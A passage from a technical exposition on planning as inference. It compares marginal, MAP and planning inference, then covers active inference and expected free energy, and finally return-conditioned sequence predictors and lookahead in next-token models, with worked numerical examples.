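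The marginal and planning terms differ by exactly H(a | x), the entropy of the policy, and this difference is the planning correction. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) gives the correction in the same form. In the door example, going through door A and tossing a coin for the room has an average log-weight of log 0.6 = −0.51. Marginal inference adds 0.69 for the entropy of the coin toss, which brings the total to 0.18, higher than the 0 for walking straight to the best room behind door B. Planning leaves out the entropy, so it compares −0.51 with 0 and prefers door B.

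Marginal MAP subtracts something further, the mutual information between state and action, which measures how much the action depends on the state. A policy that reacts to what happens pays a penalty, so the best result is a fixed list of actions. For every problem, the best scores come in this order:

MAP and uniform-prior marginal ≤ marginal MAP ≤ planning ≤ marginal

Marginal MAP therefore comes closest to the planning score among the types that never exceed it. It is also the hardest to compute. On an ordinary Markov decision process, the other four types, including planning, are all tractable, while marginal MAP in general is not, so planning is easier than finding the best fixed list of actions.

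In message passing, the planning correction changes one operation. The backward message becomes

m(x) = max over a of Σ P(x′ | x, a) m(x′)

where the sum runs over next states. Ordinary belief propagation would sum over the actions as well. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues call the new algorithm value belief propagation. On an ordinary Markov decision process, one backward and one forward pass give the exact optimum, and the backward messages are those of value iteration, a classical planning method. The forward messages give the probability of being in each state under the best policy. In larger problems, where the state has many interacting parts, the graph contains loops and the algorithm is only approximate, as belief propagation is.

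### The price of counting on luck

The courier's row of −0.69 shows that planning inference, too, takes the pass when λ is 1. To see why, we can combine the log-probabilities of the transitions with their entropy. The planning score, again with a known start, then becomes

average reward under q − (1/λ) × (divergence of q's odds from the true odds)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of odds agree. Changing the odds from even to certain that the pass is open incurs a penalty of log 2 ≈ 0.69 but raises the average reward by 5. The change is worthwhile because the resulting score of −0.69 is better than −1.

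Lowering λ raises the penalty for departing from the true odds. The penalty for treating good luck as certain is 0.69/λ, so the ring road wins once λ falls below about 0.69. At λ = 0.1 the best score for the pass is −3.8, and at 0.01 it is −4.9. As λ approaches 0, the penalty for any departure grows without limit, the score of the pass approaches its true average of −5, and planning inference maximises expected reward in the ordinary sense. Larger values of λ describe a planner that favours risk, which is not necessarily a mistake.

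Nuijten and colleagues describe the entropy correction as a penalty on plans that depend on lucky outcomes. An earlier paper from the same group, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), says the correction turns the inference into maximisation of expected reward. The courier example shows that the correction alone is not enough, because removing the policy's entropy leaves the pass at −0.69 and the ring road at −1. Nuijten and colleagues' description becomes true once the odds are also held at their true values, or λ goes to 0.

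### How much the correction matters in practice

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues first compared the types of inference on 5,000 synthetic problems with random dynamics. Each problem had four time steps, two possible actions, and a single all-or-nothing reward at the end. The dynamics ranged from nearly deterministic to almost completely random. The problems were small enough to compute exact answers, which is normally infeasible.

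In very random problems, value belief propagation estimated the achievable reward better and chose better next actions than every other type of inference, even though it was only approximate. In nearly deterministic problems, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better, because ignoring chance caused almost no error there, while value belief propagation still made approximation errors.

A second test isolated the effect of not being able to react. An agent occupies one of six positions and must be in position 0, the goal, after its last move. It also controls a knob with settings from 0 to 5. At setting 5, the agent can jump to any position, but the right jump depends on where it is, and it is thrown to a random position whenever it is on the goal too early. Lowering the setting gives the agent less control over its jumps but a greater chance of landing on the goal whatever it does. The reward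 for reaching the goal is 1 with the knob at 5 and 0.33 at any lower setting.

Value belief propagation left the knob at 5, waited, checked its position and jumped at the last moment, receiving a reward of 1. The comparison method was an idealised version of SOGBOFA-LC, a planner that uses marginal MAP. It spent its first five moves turning the knob down to 0 and received 0.33. It replanned at every step, so it could have reacted, but each plan assumed a fixed list of future actions. A perfect MAP planner averaged about 0.13.

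The third test used six domains from the 2011 International Probabilistic Planning Competition, including lifts, road traffic and the maintenance of a computer network. Each domain had ten problems of 40 steps, with 30 simulated runs per problem. In the four domains that were almost deterministic, value belief propagation was competitive with the best existing methods. In the two with more randomness, Game of Life and SysAdmin, it clearly beat SOGBOFA-LC, a version of which had come second in the 2018 competition. These two still scored only 0.18 and 0.23 on a randomness scale from 0 to 1, well below the levels at which value belief propagation had won most clearly in the synthetic problems.

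Nuijten and colleagues ran belief propagation with and without the planning correction for 1,000 episodes in each of three grid worlds, and found smaller effects. On Frozen Lake, where the agent must avoid holes in the ice, the success rate was 51.9 per cent without the correction and 54.5 per cent with it, a difference within the margin of error. In Wumpus World, which has hidden pits and a monster, it rose from 1.2 to 5.5 per cent with the correction. In RockSample, where the agent decides which rocks to collect, both versions walked straight to the exit every time. Terms that reward gathering information produced much larger gains. An observer would struggle to tell from behaviour alone whether the planning correction was there.

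### Turning decisions into diagnoses and back

Work on influence diagrams, which are graphical models with decision and utility nodes, had identified the same difference decades earlier. *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees* (1994) observes that inference in a belief network only sums variables out, whereas maximising expected utility alternates between summing over chance variables and maximising over decisions. *Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making* (Liu and Ihler, 2012) treats this alternation as a more general form of inference, with the familiar types as special cases.

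Other researchers removed the difference by rewriting the problem. For a single decision, Cooper's *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* runs inference once for each option and picks the one with the highest probability of success. That probability is a rescaled utility rather than an exponential. On this scale a ten-hour delay scores 0 and a parcel on time scores 1, so the ring road gets 0.9 and the pass averages 0.5. If we instead condition on success with a uniform prior over the routes, the ring road is still favored, with a posterior probability of 0.9/1.4 = 0.64. Conditioning on success still makes an open pass more likely, but the routes are now ranked by average reward. Taking the pass is therefore not a reliable sign of ordinary inference, because the choice depends on how rewards are turned into probabilities.

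*Equivalences between Maximum a Posteriori Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Mauá, 2014) extends the translation to problems with many decisions and proves that it works in both directions, so an algorithm for either problem can solve the other with a small overhead. Mauá uses "MAP" for what the table above calls marginal MAP. The translation from decisions to inference has four steps.

1. Split each decision into several variables, one for each situation in which the decision-maker might have to take it. If the courier hears a radio report before leaving, "which route" becomes "which route if the report is good" and "which route if the report is bad". Together, the values of these variables spell out a policy.
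2. If there are several utilities, merge them into one.
3. Give every decision variable a uniform prior.
4. Replace the utility with a yes-or-no variable whose probability of "yes" is the rescaled utility, and fix it to "yes".

The most probable values of the decision variables, with everything else summed out, are then the best policy. In Mauá's translation these variables stand for entries in a policy, whereas in Lázaro-Gredilla's comparison they stand for actions, so marginal MAP can only produce a fixed list of actions there. A researcher who recognises marginal MAP in a network still has to find out what its variables represent before concluding that the network cannot plan ahead for different circumstances.

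In the other direction, Mauá turns a diagnosis into a decision problem. For every unknown variable, he adds a decision with the same possible values, which acts as a guess. The utility is 1 if all the guesses are right and the evidence variables take their observed values, and 0 otherwise. The best strategy is then to guess the most probable explanation. An algorithm that maximises expected utility can therefore be doing only diagnosis, just as an optimal-control algorithm can be predicting symbols.

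The overhead is small only if each decision depends on few observations, because each additional yes-or-no observation doubles the number of variables the decision needs. Mauá also warns that the translation can add loops to a graph that had none, which may turn an easy problem into a hard one. These are limits on efficiency, and a network that solves small problems or approximates could stay within them.

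### Whether a precise label can exclude planning

The researcher from the beginning could now object that "inference" was too vague a label, since the table lists planning inference as a separate type. The researcher could argue that if a network demonstrably computes marginals, it is surely not planning, because it sums over actions where planning inference takes a maximum.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that in deterministic problems, MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference have the same optimum, so identifying one of them does not rule out the others. Marginal inference still differs, as in the example of the doors, but that difference disappears if the reward is all-or-nothing. The posterior then gives positive probability only to actions that can still reach the goal, which is why the manager in the corridor could rely on it.

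Nor is there a natural boundary between marginal and planning inference. To keep the messages of value belief propagation well behaved, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues mix the two entropy terms, with a share ε for the marginal one and 1 − ε for the planning one. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the backward message becomes

m(x) = (Σ Q(x, a)^(1/ε))^ε

where the sum runs over actions and Q(x, a) is the sum inside the earlier message. At ε = 1 this is the plain sum of ordinary inference, and as ε approaches 0 it becomes the maximum. Behind door A the message is 0.6 × 2^ε, which falls from 1.2 to 0.6, and behind door B it is always 1. The probability of choosing door A changes smoothly:

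| ε | 1 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of door A | 0.545 | 0.539 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0 |

A measurement of the network's outputs with an error of 0.01 could not distinguish ε = 0.95 from ε = 1. The value of ε can also change while the algorithm runs. In their experiments, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues typically set ε to one divided by the iteration number, with a minimum of 0.01. The algorithm is therefore ordinary belief propagation at the first iteration, where ε = 1, and very close to planning inference by the hundredth. Most of its message updates are the same throughout.

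They also prove that the mixture is the exact solution for a planner who values reward plus a bonus for keeping the policy random, where ε is the size of that bonus multiplied by λ. Setting ε to 1 gives ordinary marginal inference, even when outcomes are random. Marginal inference is therefore optimal planning for someone who prefers varied actions and likes risk.

The objection also fails because a system that plans badly is still planning. A dispatcher who sends couriers over the pass with probability 0.576 is taking foolish risks, but still selects routes by where the model predicts they lead. If the pass were always closed, the same calculation would send almost nobody over it. Knowing the precise type of inference is more useful for predicting a planner's mistakes than for deciding whether it plans. Exact conditioning with exponential rewards leads to overconfident gambles, and marginal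 MAP leads to plans like the one that gave up two-thirds of the reward to avoid having to react.

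## Active inference agents, whose goals are written as expectations

An active inference agent's goal is a prior belief inside its model, so a query need not mention it. In most of the examples so far, the goal was instead something the calculation held fixed, such as the robot's final cell or an optimality variable set to "yes". A researcher who tried to detect planning by checking what a network's queries hold fixed would therefore miss an active inference agent.

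### Free energy

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. According to this principle, living things behave as if they were minimizing free energy, a measure of how badly their beliefs fit what they sense. They can lower it by changing either their beliefs or their sensations. For example, a person who feels colder than expected can conclude that the room is cold or put on a jumper. Friston and other proponents, such as Thomas Parr, Lancelot Da Costa and Bert de Vries, call the first kind of change perception and the second action.

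In active inference, wanting to be warm amounts to expecting to be warm. A cold person who holds that expectation too firmly to revise it reaches for a jumper instead. *From pixels to planning* (2024) treats preferred outcomes this way, as prior beliefs that constrain planning.

Variational free energy, F, makes the idea exact. Let y be an observation, x the hidden state behind it, p the model and q the current belief about x. Then

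F = average under q of log [q(x) / p(x, y)] = (divergence of q from the posterior) − log p(y)

Suppose the commuter from the first section sees that the bus is late. Snow with a late bus has a joint probability of 0.15, and no snow with a late bus has 0.16. If the commuter still puts the probability of snow at 20 per cent, F is 1.35. Revising the belief to the posterior, 48 per cent, lowers F to 1.17, and no other belief gives a lower value. This 1.17 is −log 0.31, the surprise of seeing a late bus, which only a different observation could reduce. A punctual bus has a surprise of 0.37, so somebody who could grit the road overnight would lower free energy by acting.

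### Expected free energy

A planner cannot compute F for observations that have not arrived yet. Active inference instead scores each plan by its expected free energy, G, where lower is better. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, split it into three terms, and the 2026 version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* does the same:

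G = risk + ambiguity − novelty

- Risk is the divergence of the states that the plan should lead to from the preferred distribution of states.
- Ambiguity is the average entropy of the observations for somebody who already knows the state and the model's unknown parameters, θ.
- Novelty is how much the observations should change beliefs about θ.

For example, a hiker will sleep either in a valley or on a ridge. The hiker's preference is a prior of 0.7 for the valley and 0.3 for the ridge. The unknown θ is whether a distant hut is open, which has probability 0.5. From the ridge, the hiker can see the hut's lamp, which is lit only if the hut is open. In the valley, fog produces a glow half the time, whether or not the hut is open. One path leads to the valley and another to the ridge. A poorly marked shortcut leads to the valley with probability 0.9 and otherwise to the ridge.

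| | Risk | Ambiguity | Novelty | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley path | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Shortcut | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Ridge path | 1.20 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The hiker prefers the valley but climbs to the ridge because of what is visible from there. The shortcut has the lowest risk because risk measures how far a plan's predicted outcomes differ from the preferred distribution. That distribution gives the ridge 30 per cent, so the shortcut, which sometimes ends there, matches it better than a plan that never does. A planner who maximised reward would not value this variety and would always choose the valley path.

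Leaving out some of the terms in expected free energy gives other methods. The first version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, which de Vries and colleagues released in April 2025, notes that the risk term alone gives KL control, a known control method. The information-seeking terms alone give Bayesian experimental design, in which a scientist picks the experiment that should teach the most.

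### Building the objective from ordinary inference

In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten and colleagues arrive at expected free energy by adding entropy terms to ordinary inference. They start with a model of states, actions, observations and θ, and multiply it by a preference prior for every future state and observation. Apart from a constant, this prior is the same factor that an optimality variable contributes when it is fixed to "yes".

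Minimising the free energy of this model is marginal inference. Adding the planning correction gives what they call cross-entropy planning, which favours policies whose predicted states have a high average log-preference. Subtracting the entropy of the next state turns the objective into risk, and adding two terms for the observations gives the full expected free energy. In the table, a is the action, x and x′ are the states before and after it, and y is the observation made in x′. The last column applies each objective to the hiker.

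| Objective | Added to the free energy at each step | Hiker's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | 0 | Valley path most probable |
| Cross-entropy planning | H(a \| x) | Valley path |
| Risk-minimising planning | H(a \| x) − H(x′ \| x, a) | Shortcut |
| Planning by expected free energy | H(a \| x) − H(x′ \| x, a) + 2H(y \| x′, θ) − H(y \| x′) | Ridge path |

The planning correction has a plus sign here because the agent minimizes free energy. The hiker's choices depend on the odds staying at their true values. The planning correction alone does not guarantee this, as the courier's gamble showed.

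The two observation terms add up to ambiguity minus novelty. One copy of H(y | x′, θ) is the ambiguity, and the second copy minus H(y | x′) is the negative of the novelty. On the ridge, the lamp is unpredictable beforehand, but somebody who knows about the hut can predict it with certainty, so the terms add up to 2 × 0 − 0.69 = −0.69. In the valley, they add up to 2 × 0.69 − 0.69 = 0.69.

Nuijten and colleagues conclude that specifying a planning method requires three choices:

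- the generative model, which includes the preference priors
- the role of each variable: whether it is an action, a hidden state, an unknown parameter or an observation
- the entropy correction, which selects the objective and is the only one of the three that makes a method active inference

The modeller has to assign each variable a role, such as action or hidden state, because ordinary variational inference treats all variables alike. In the courier's problem, if the modeller labelled "pass open" as an action, the planner would simply choose for the pass to be open. If the modeller labelled the route as a hidden state, the planning correction would not apply to it, and the algorithm would infer which way the parcel came, as the clerk does.

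The entropy correction for active inference has changed recently. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) gave a version without the planning correction and with only a single H(y | x′, θ) for the observations. It used the April 2025 definition, in which ambiguity is H(y | x′), the unpredictability of observations when θ is unknown. Subtracting novelty from this ambiguity leaves H(y | x′, θ). Under this older definition, the valley path scores 1.05, the shortcut 0.74 and the ridge path 1.20, and the hiker takes the shortcut. Knowing that a network "does active inference" would therefore not be enough to predict which path the hiker would take.

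### Tests of the information-seeking terms

Nuijten and colleagues also tested the information-seeking terms in the last section's three grid worlds, where the agent does not fully know the layout.

- In Frozen Lake, two holes lie hidden in a grid of 16 cells. The agent's readings of distant cells are unreliable, but a scan makes all readings nearly certain for the rest of the episode.
- In RockSample, the agent knows where three rocks are but not which are good. Taking a good rock earns 2 points, taking a bad one costs 3, and leaving the grid earns 1. The agent can check a rock from a distance, which gives one noisy reading.
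- In Wumpus World, the agent is looking for gold, and a scan sharpens its readings for one step only.

| | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Cross-entropy planning | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimising planning | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
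| Planning by expected free energy | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The earlier method, from the same group, responds to ambiguity but has no novelty term. It does well on Frozen Lake because a scan there permanently reduces ambiguity. Checking a rock, however, does not affect later observations, so it is useful only for what it teaches the agent about θ. Taking an unchecked rock loses half a point on average, and every method without a novelty term went straight to the exit. The full method checked first and collected 98.7 per cent of the good rocks.

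Nuijten and colleagues argue that active inference needs both the planning correction and the information-seeking terms, but they did not test the information-seeking terms without the planning correction. The 2026 version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* did. One of its tests extends the problem from the last section, in which an agent could turn down a knob to avoid having to react. The goal is now in one of two places, and the agent can visit a cue that reveals which. With the information-seeking terms alone, the agent reached the goal in all 200 episodes. With the planning correction alone, it reached the goal in 17 per cent of episodes. With neither, it always took the safe option, which was worth a third of the full reward.

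In another test, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nine cells around it. With marginal inference, it succeeded in 4 per cent of episodes. Adding either the planning correction or the information-seeking terms raised this to 89 per cent. None of these experiments shows that combining the two works better than using the information-seeking terms alone, though the theoretical argument for combining them may be sound.

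There is better evidence that the planner must also take into account its own later reactions. Standard planning by expected free energy scores fixed lists of actions, and in the maze with the knob it reached the goal in 61 per cent of episodes. Sophisticated Inference, a version that searches a tree of possible futures and picks a separate action for each branch, reached it in 94 per cent. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, attribute the advantage to letting later actions depend on later states, rather than to the tree search. When they removed this dependence from their own method but kept the information-seeking terms, the agent could no longer use what it learned to succeed reliably.

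### Where the curiosity comes from

Friston and others motivate expected free energy with an argument from consistency. If everything an organism does minimises free energy, its choice of plans must too. Future observations are uncertain, so the organism can only choose plans that minimise free energy by minimising its expected value. On this argument, curiosity would follow from free energy minimisation and would not need to be added separately.

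Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object that expected free energy is not the natural extension of free energy to the future. Let p̂ be the model with the preferences included. They compare two quantities, each averaged over the predicted states and observations:

- Free energy of the future: log [q(x | y) / p̂(x, y)]
- Expected free energy: log [q(x | plan) / p̂(x, y)]

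The free energy of the future uses the belief about x after seeing y, as ordinary free energy does, while the expected free energy uses the belief from before seeing y. As a result, information gain raises the free energy of the future but lowers the expected free energy. An agent that minimised the free energy of the future would pursue its preferences while exploring as little as possible. Millidge and colleagues show that subtracting the information gain from the free energy of the future gives exactly the expected free energy, and they conclude that the curiosity is there "by construction".

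De Vries and colleagues offered an answer in the April 2025 version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* by adding "epistemic priors" to the model, which make informative outcomes more probable. For example, one of these priors is proportional to the exponential of how far an observation would move beliefs about θ. Minimising the ordinary variational free energy of the enlarged model then minimises the average of G plus a complexity term, which penalises departures from the model's predictions. They presented this as restoring the agreement between planning and the free energy principle, but reported no simulations.

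The 2026 version adds the experiments and makes more modest claims about the priors. In it, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries explain that they constructed the priors to produce expected free energy. Unlike an ordinary prior, which is fixed before inference begins, these priors also depend on the posterior they help determine, so the algorithm has to adjust both until they agree.

The reformulation proves that planning by expected free energy can be written as free energy minimisation, but not that minimising free energy leads to such planning, because the curiosity now comes from specially built priors instead of a specially built objective. The objection therefore stands. Engineers train many ordinary statistical models by minimising variational free energy, so finding that a network does this is not evidence that it seeks information or pursues goals.

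### Telling a preference from a prediction

Suppose an inspector finds the hiker's prior inside a network, as a factor that assigns 0.7 to the valley and 0.3 to the ridge. Like the factor for popular places in the corridor example, this factor might be a preference or only a record of where hikers sleep.

An expectation acts as a preference when it differs from what the model would otherwise predict. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) therefore represents indifference to a variable by setting the preference prior equal to the prediction, which amounts to "liking whatever we predict will happen". Millidge and colleagues propose an agent that keeps an accurate model and a biased copy of it, and acts to reduce the difference between them. Someone who found both models could identify the agent's goal by comparing them.

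A network that stored only the product of its forecast and preference would be harder to interpret. If the accurate forecast for the valley is 0.4 and the preference is 0.7, multiplying and rescaling gives 0.61. The inspector can't separate the forecast from the preference using this number alone, but can compare it with records of where hikers sleep. If only 40 per cent sleep in the valley, either the forecast is mistaken or the number partly reflects a preference. If it is a mistake, more data should move the number towards 0.4.

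This comparison can fail when an agent is good at achieving its goals. A healthy person's body expects a temperature of about 37 degrees, and years of readings would match that expectation because shivering and sweating keep the temperature there. To tell a goal from a prediction, the inspector needs to know what would happen without the agent's actions, or has to disturb something and watch how the agent responds. If the room turns cold, the body shivers to stay near 37 degrees, whereas a system that only predicts body temperature lowers its forecast.

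Knowing the role of each variable also helps. If the network selects the path that best fits the factor of 0.7, and its output determines which path the hiker takes, the factor is working as a goal. If the output only fills in a table of expected campers, the same factor is part of a forecast, which may be inaccurate. The free energy formula does not show which case applies, so the inspector has to find out what the output is connected to.

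Showing that a system's behaviour fits active inference would not show that the system is an agent, because the same description also fits things that are not agents. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) argues that anything that organises itself will appear to minimise expected free energy, and that its actions will appear to fulfil prior beliefs about the outside world.

A novelty term inside the network would be stronger evidence of planning than a preference prior, because forecasting where a hiker will sleep does not normally require calculating how much the forecaster would learn by going to look. But the term might be part of a model of a curious hiker, just as the traffic model may have to work out a driver's best route.

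## Sequence predictors asked to continue from a good outcome

An active inference agent stores its goal as a prior in its model. A network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence may store no goal, but it can still produce a plan if someone writes the desired result at the start of the sequence and lets the network continue.

### Asking for a high score

The best-known example is *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), a transformer trained on records of video games and simulated robots. Each time step in a record lists the return-to-go (the sum of all rewards still to come), the state and the action. The network learns to predict each action from the items before it. The return-to-go can be calculated because the episodes are already over when training starts.

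An operator gives the network a high target return and the current state, and the network outputs an action. The operator carries out the action, subtracts the resulting reward from the target, adds the new state to the input, and runs the network again.

In the corridor, a network trained on records of random journeys will predict "right" with near certainty if its context begins with "ended in cell 2". This is the same posterior as before, but the network needs no backward messages because each record begins with its outcome. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on a graph, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from the goal. Their network was trained only on random walks, but it produced shortest paths when they steered it towards the highest possible returns.

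"Decision Transformer" tested a network trained on 1 per cent of a large archive of play from four Atari games. On a scale where a professional gamer scores 100, the network scored 268 on Breakout and 106 on Pong, close to or above the leading conventional method, but only 15 on Qbert, where that method scored 104. On simulated walking robots it averaged 74.7, against 63.9 for the conventional method and 46.4 for plain imitation without a requested return. Imitating only the best part of the data often did about as well, which suggests that the requested return largely serves to select which records the network imitates.

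Diffuser, which Janner, Du and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts a whole trajectory of states and actions at once. It is a diffusion model trained to remove noise from recorded trajectories, so it can turn pure noise into a new trajectory that resembles them. To plan a route, the user fixes the first and last states and the model fills in the rest, much as image software fills a gap in a photograph. To pursue rewards instead, the user steers each denoising step towards trajectories with a higher estimated return. A robot can carry out the first action and then plan again.

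Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe this kind of planning as adding energies, where a lower energy means a higher probability. One energy describes which robot movements are plausible, and others express a destination or an obstacle. Adding energies multiplies probabilities, so the destination enters the calculation as Levine's optimality variables do. The user can change the destination without retraining the model, though Dai and Du warn that the result depends on the accuracy of the energies and their relative scaling.

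*DT-JEPA* (2026) lists successors to Decision Transformer that accept a desired future state or a demonstration of the task in place of a return. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), names trajectory stitching, which means joining the good parts of different records, as the central limitation of the approach. Suppose one traveller walked from the station to the square and then got lost, and another walked from the park through the square to the museum. A planner with a value function learns that the square is a good place to be, so it can send a visitor from the station to the museum. A model that only conditions on success has no record of a successful trip from the station to imitate.

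### Seeing a move and making it

You have evidence of rain when a colleague who has read the forecast picks up an umbrella, but not when you hand them one. Sequence predictors can confuse these two cases when they act, because both look the same in a record.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give a minimal example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A predictor learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. When it sees the expert open box 1, Bayes' rule correctly gives

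P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

Now the predictor has to imitate the expert. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and a random draw picks box 1. If the predictor adds this move to its context as though the expert had made it, the same formula applies, and it predicts the prize with certainty. The true probability is still 1/2, and Ortega and colleagues call this kind of error a delusion.

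To avoid it, the predictor must treat its own move as an intervention, written do(open 1). An intervention cuts the link between the prize's position and the choice, so the move leaves the probability where it was:

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = 1/2

The correct answer depends on what causes what, which the records don't show. If a host put the prize into whichever box the player chose, the records would look the same, but opening box 1 would guarantee the prize.

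In a longer example, the best of five slot machines pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert picks the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. If an imitator tries machine 3, wins nothing and counts its own choice as evidence, the probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20 to 33 per cent, because an expert's choice would outweigh one loss. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the probability falls to about 8 per cent. Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds for each method. Imitators that counted their choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs, while those that treated them as interventions ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three.

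A requested outcome can mislead the predictor in the same way. The words "prize found" at the start were chosen by the person making the request, so they carry no information about where the prize is. A predictor that conditions on them may rely on luck, as the courier did. These problems do not arise when the records include everything the expert knew, as they do in the corridor.

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the network makes its own moves and the expert then reveals what the right move would have been. They considered the problem open when only a fixed set of recordings is available.

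A language model risks treating its own guesses as evidence whenever it reads its own output. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". A person who wrote that name would probably have known the author, so the model's later predictions treat Maxwell as the author. Even if a researcher confirms that a network computes the exact posterior from its context, they may not know whether its next move is sensible, because that depends on who wrote the text in the context.

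### Training a predictor on its own successes

Douglas and colleagues also describe a problem that arises when nothing is hidden. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. The best first card is a diamond.

If the training data come from random players, half start with a diamond, but only a quarter of those go on to choose two more and win. Wins that start with a diamond are then 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 of all games, and wins that start with a heart are 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A predictor asked to continue a winning game therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. It would play perfectly after a diamond, but its first move reflects how often the random players lost from there. The visitor choosing between two doors made the same mistake of treating a later choice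 as random.

The remedy is to collect the predictor's winning games, train on those, and ask for a win again. After the first round, the predictor always wins once it has started with a diamond, so each further round doubles the odds of a diamond:

| Rounds of conditioning on a win | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the first card is a diamond | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
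| Probability of winning | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy in any finite problem with a yes-or-no reward at the end, provided the first policy gives every action nonzero probability. Each round consists of ordinary conditioning and prediction, and no step takes a maximum over actions.

They tested the idea on noughts and crosses, with a small transformer trained on all 255,168 possible games. When it moved first against a random opponent and was conditioned on victory, it averaged 0.71 points per game, counting a draw as half a point. Two rounds of further training on its own games raised this to 0.83. The training also raised its average without this conditioning, from 0.57 to 0.77, so some of the goal that was first supplied in the prompt was now in the weights. The unconditioned network did not improve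 when it moved second, a case missing from the new training games.

A researcher might look for planning in this network by checking its context for a requested outcome. That check would have found a request before the extra training but not afterwards, when the network played to win without one.

### Lookahead in a next-token predictor

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that an ideal language model must take later words into account, even though it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

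They compare two kinds of model. An energy-based model gives each complete text a score R and makes the text's probability proportional to exp(R). A next-token model gives a score q(s, y) to each possible next token y after the text so far, s. If R is a sum of scores r for the individual tokens, then the two models assign the same probability to every text when

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y), where V(s) = log Σ exp(q(s, y))

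The sum runs over all next tokens, and the V term is absent when y ends the text. This is the soft Bellman equation from the corridor example, with tokens as actions and the text so far as the state. Adding a given token to a given text always leads to the same next state, so no luck is involved.

The two doors can be treated as a language with four texts, A1, A2, B1 and B2, which have weights 0.6, 0.6, 1 and 0. The weights add up to 1.2 for the texts that start with A and 1 for those that start with B, so V is log 1.2 after "A" and log 1 after "B". A next-token model that matches these weights writes "A" first with probability 1.2/2.2, or about 0.545, as in ordinary inference. To match them, it has to account for the second character before it writes the first.

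The number of steps needed to convert a known R into q this way grows exponentially with the length of the text, but training avoids the conversion. Blondel and colleagues prove that the best possible next-token predictor for a set of texts has the same distribution as the best possible energy-based model, even though its training loss scores one token at a time. They also show that if no score q is off by more than ε, the divergence between the two distributions is at most 2Tε, where T is the maximum length. In experiments with very small vocabularies and short texts, both kinds of network reached the same loss.

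These results bear on a dispute about whether next-token training is short-sighted. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that it is, and that it causes planning failures. Blondel and colleagues reply that the objective is sound and the difficulty is reaching its minimum. Their theorem assumes that the network can represent any function and that training finds the best one. A real network has to estimate V, a sum over all possible futures, from the past alone, and the proof does not guarantee that it will succeed.

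Standard next-token training often doesn't teach a network to look ahead. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on puzzles in which an early entry may depend on later ones. With standard next-token training, their network solved 12.5 per cent of full-size Sudokus. They then let it run several steps ahead internally before outputting a token, and trained those steps to predict the coming tokens. Its accuracy rose to 35.5 per cent on Sudoku, and from 18.5 to 21.5 per cent on mazes.

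Blondel and colleagues' theorem also has a converse, which gives every next-token predictor a reward function. If the scores q are log-probabilities, V is always zero, and the reward for a token is the log of its predicted probability. A forecaster who gives rain a 30 per cent chance is following the optimal policy for someone who gets log 0.3 for "rain" and log 0.7 for "dry", plus the usual bonus for entropy. Being optimal for some reward is therefore not evidence of a goal. Lookahead is not evidence of one either, since V can simply measure how common the possible continuations are.

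The reward does express a preference when somebody trains the model to pursue one. Companies commonly fine-tune language models to earn a high reward R for their answers, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Blondel and colleagues give the ideal result for an answer y to a prompt x:

p(y | x) ∝ p_original(y | x) × exp(R(x, y))

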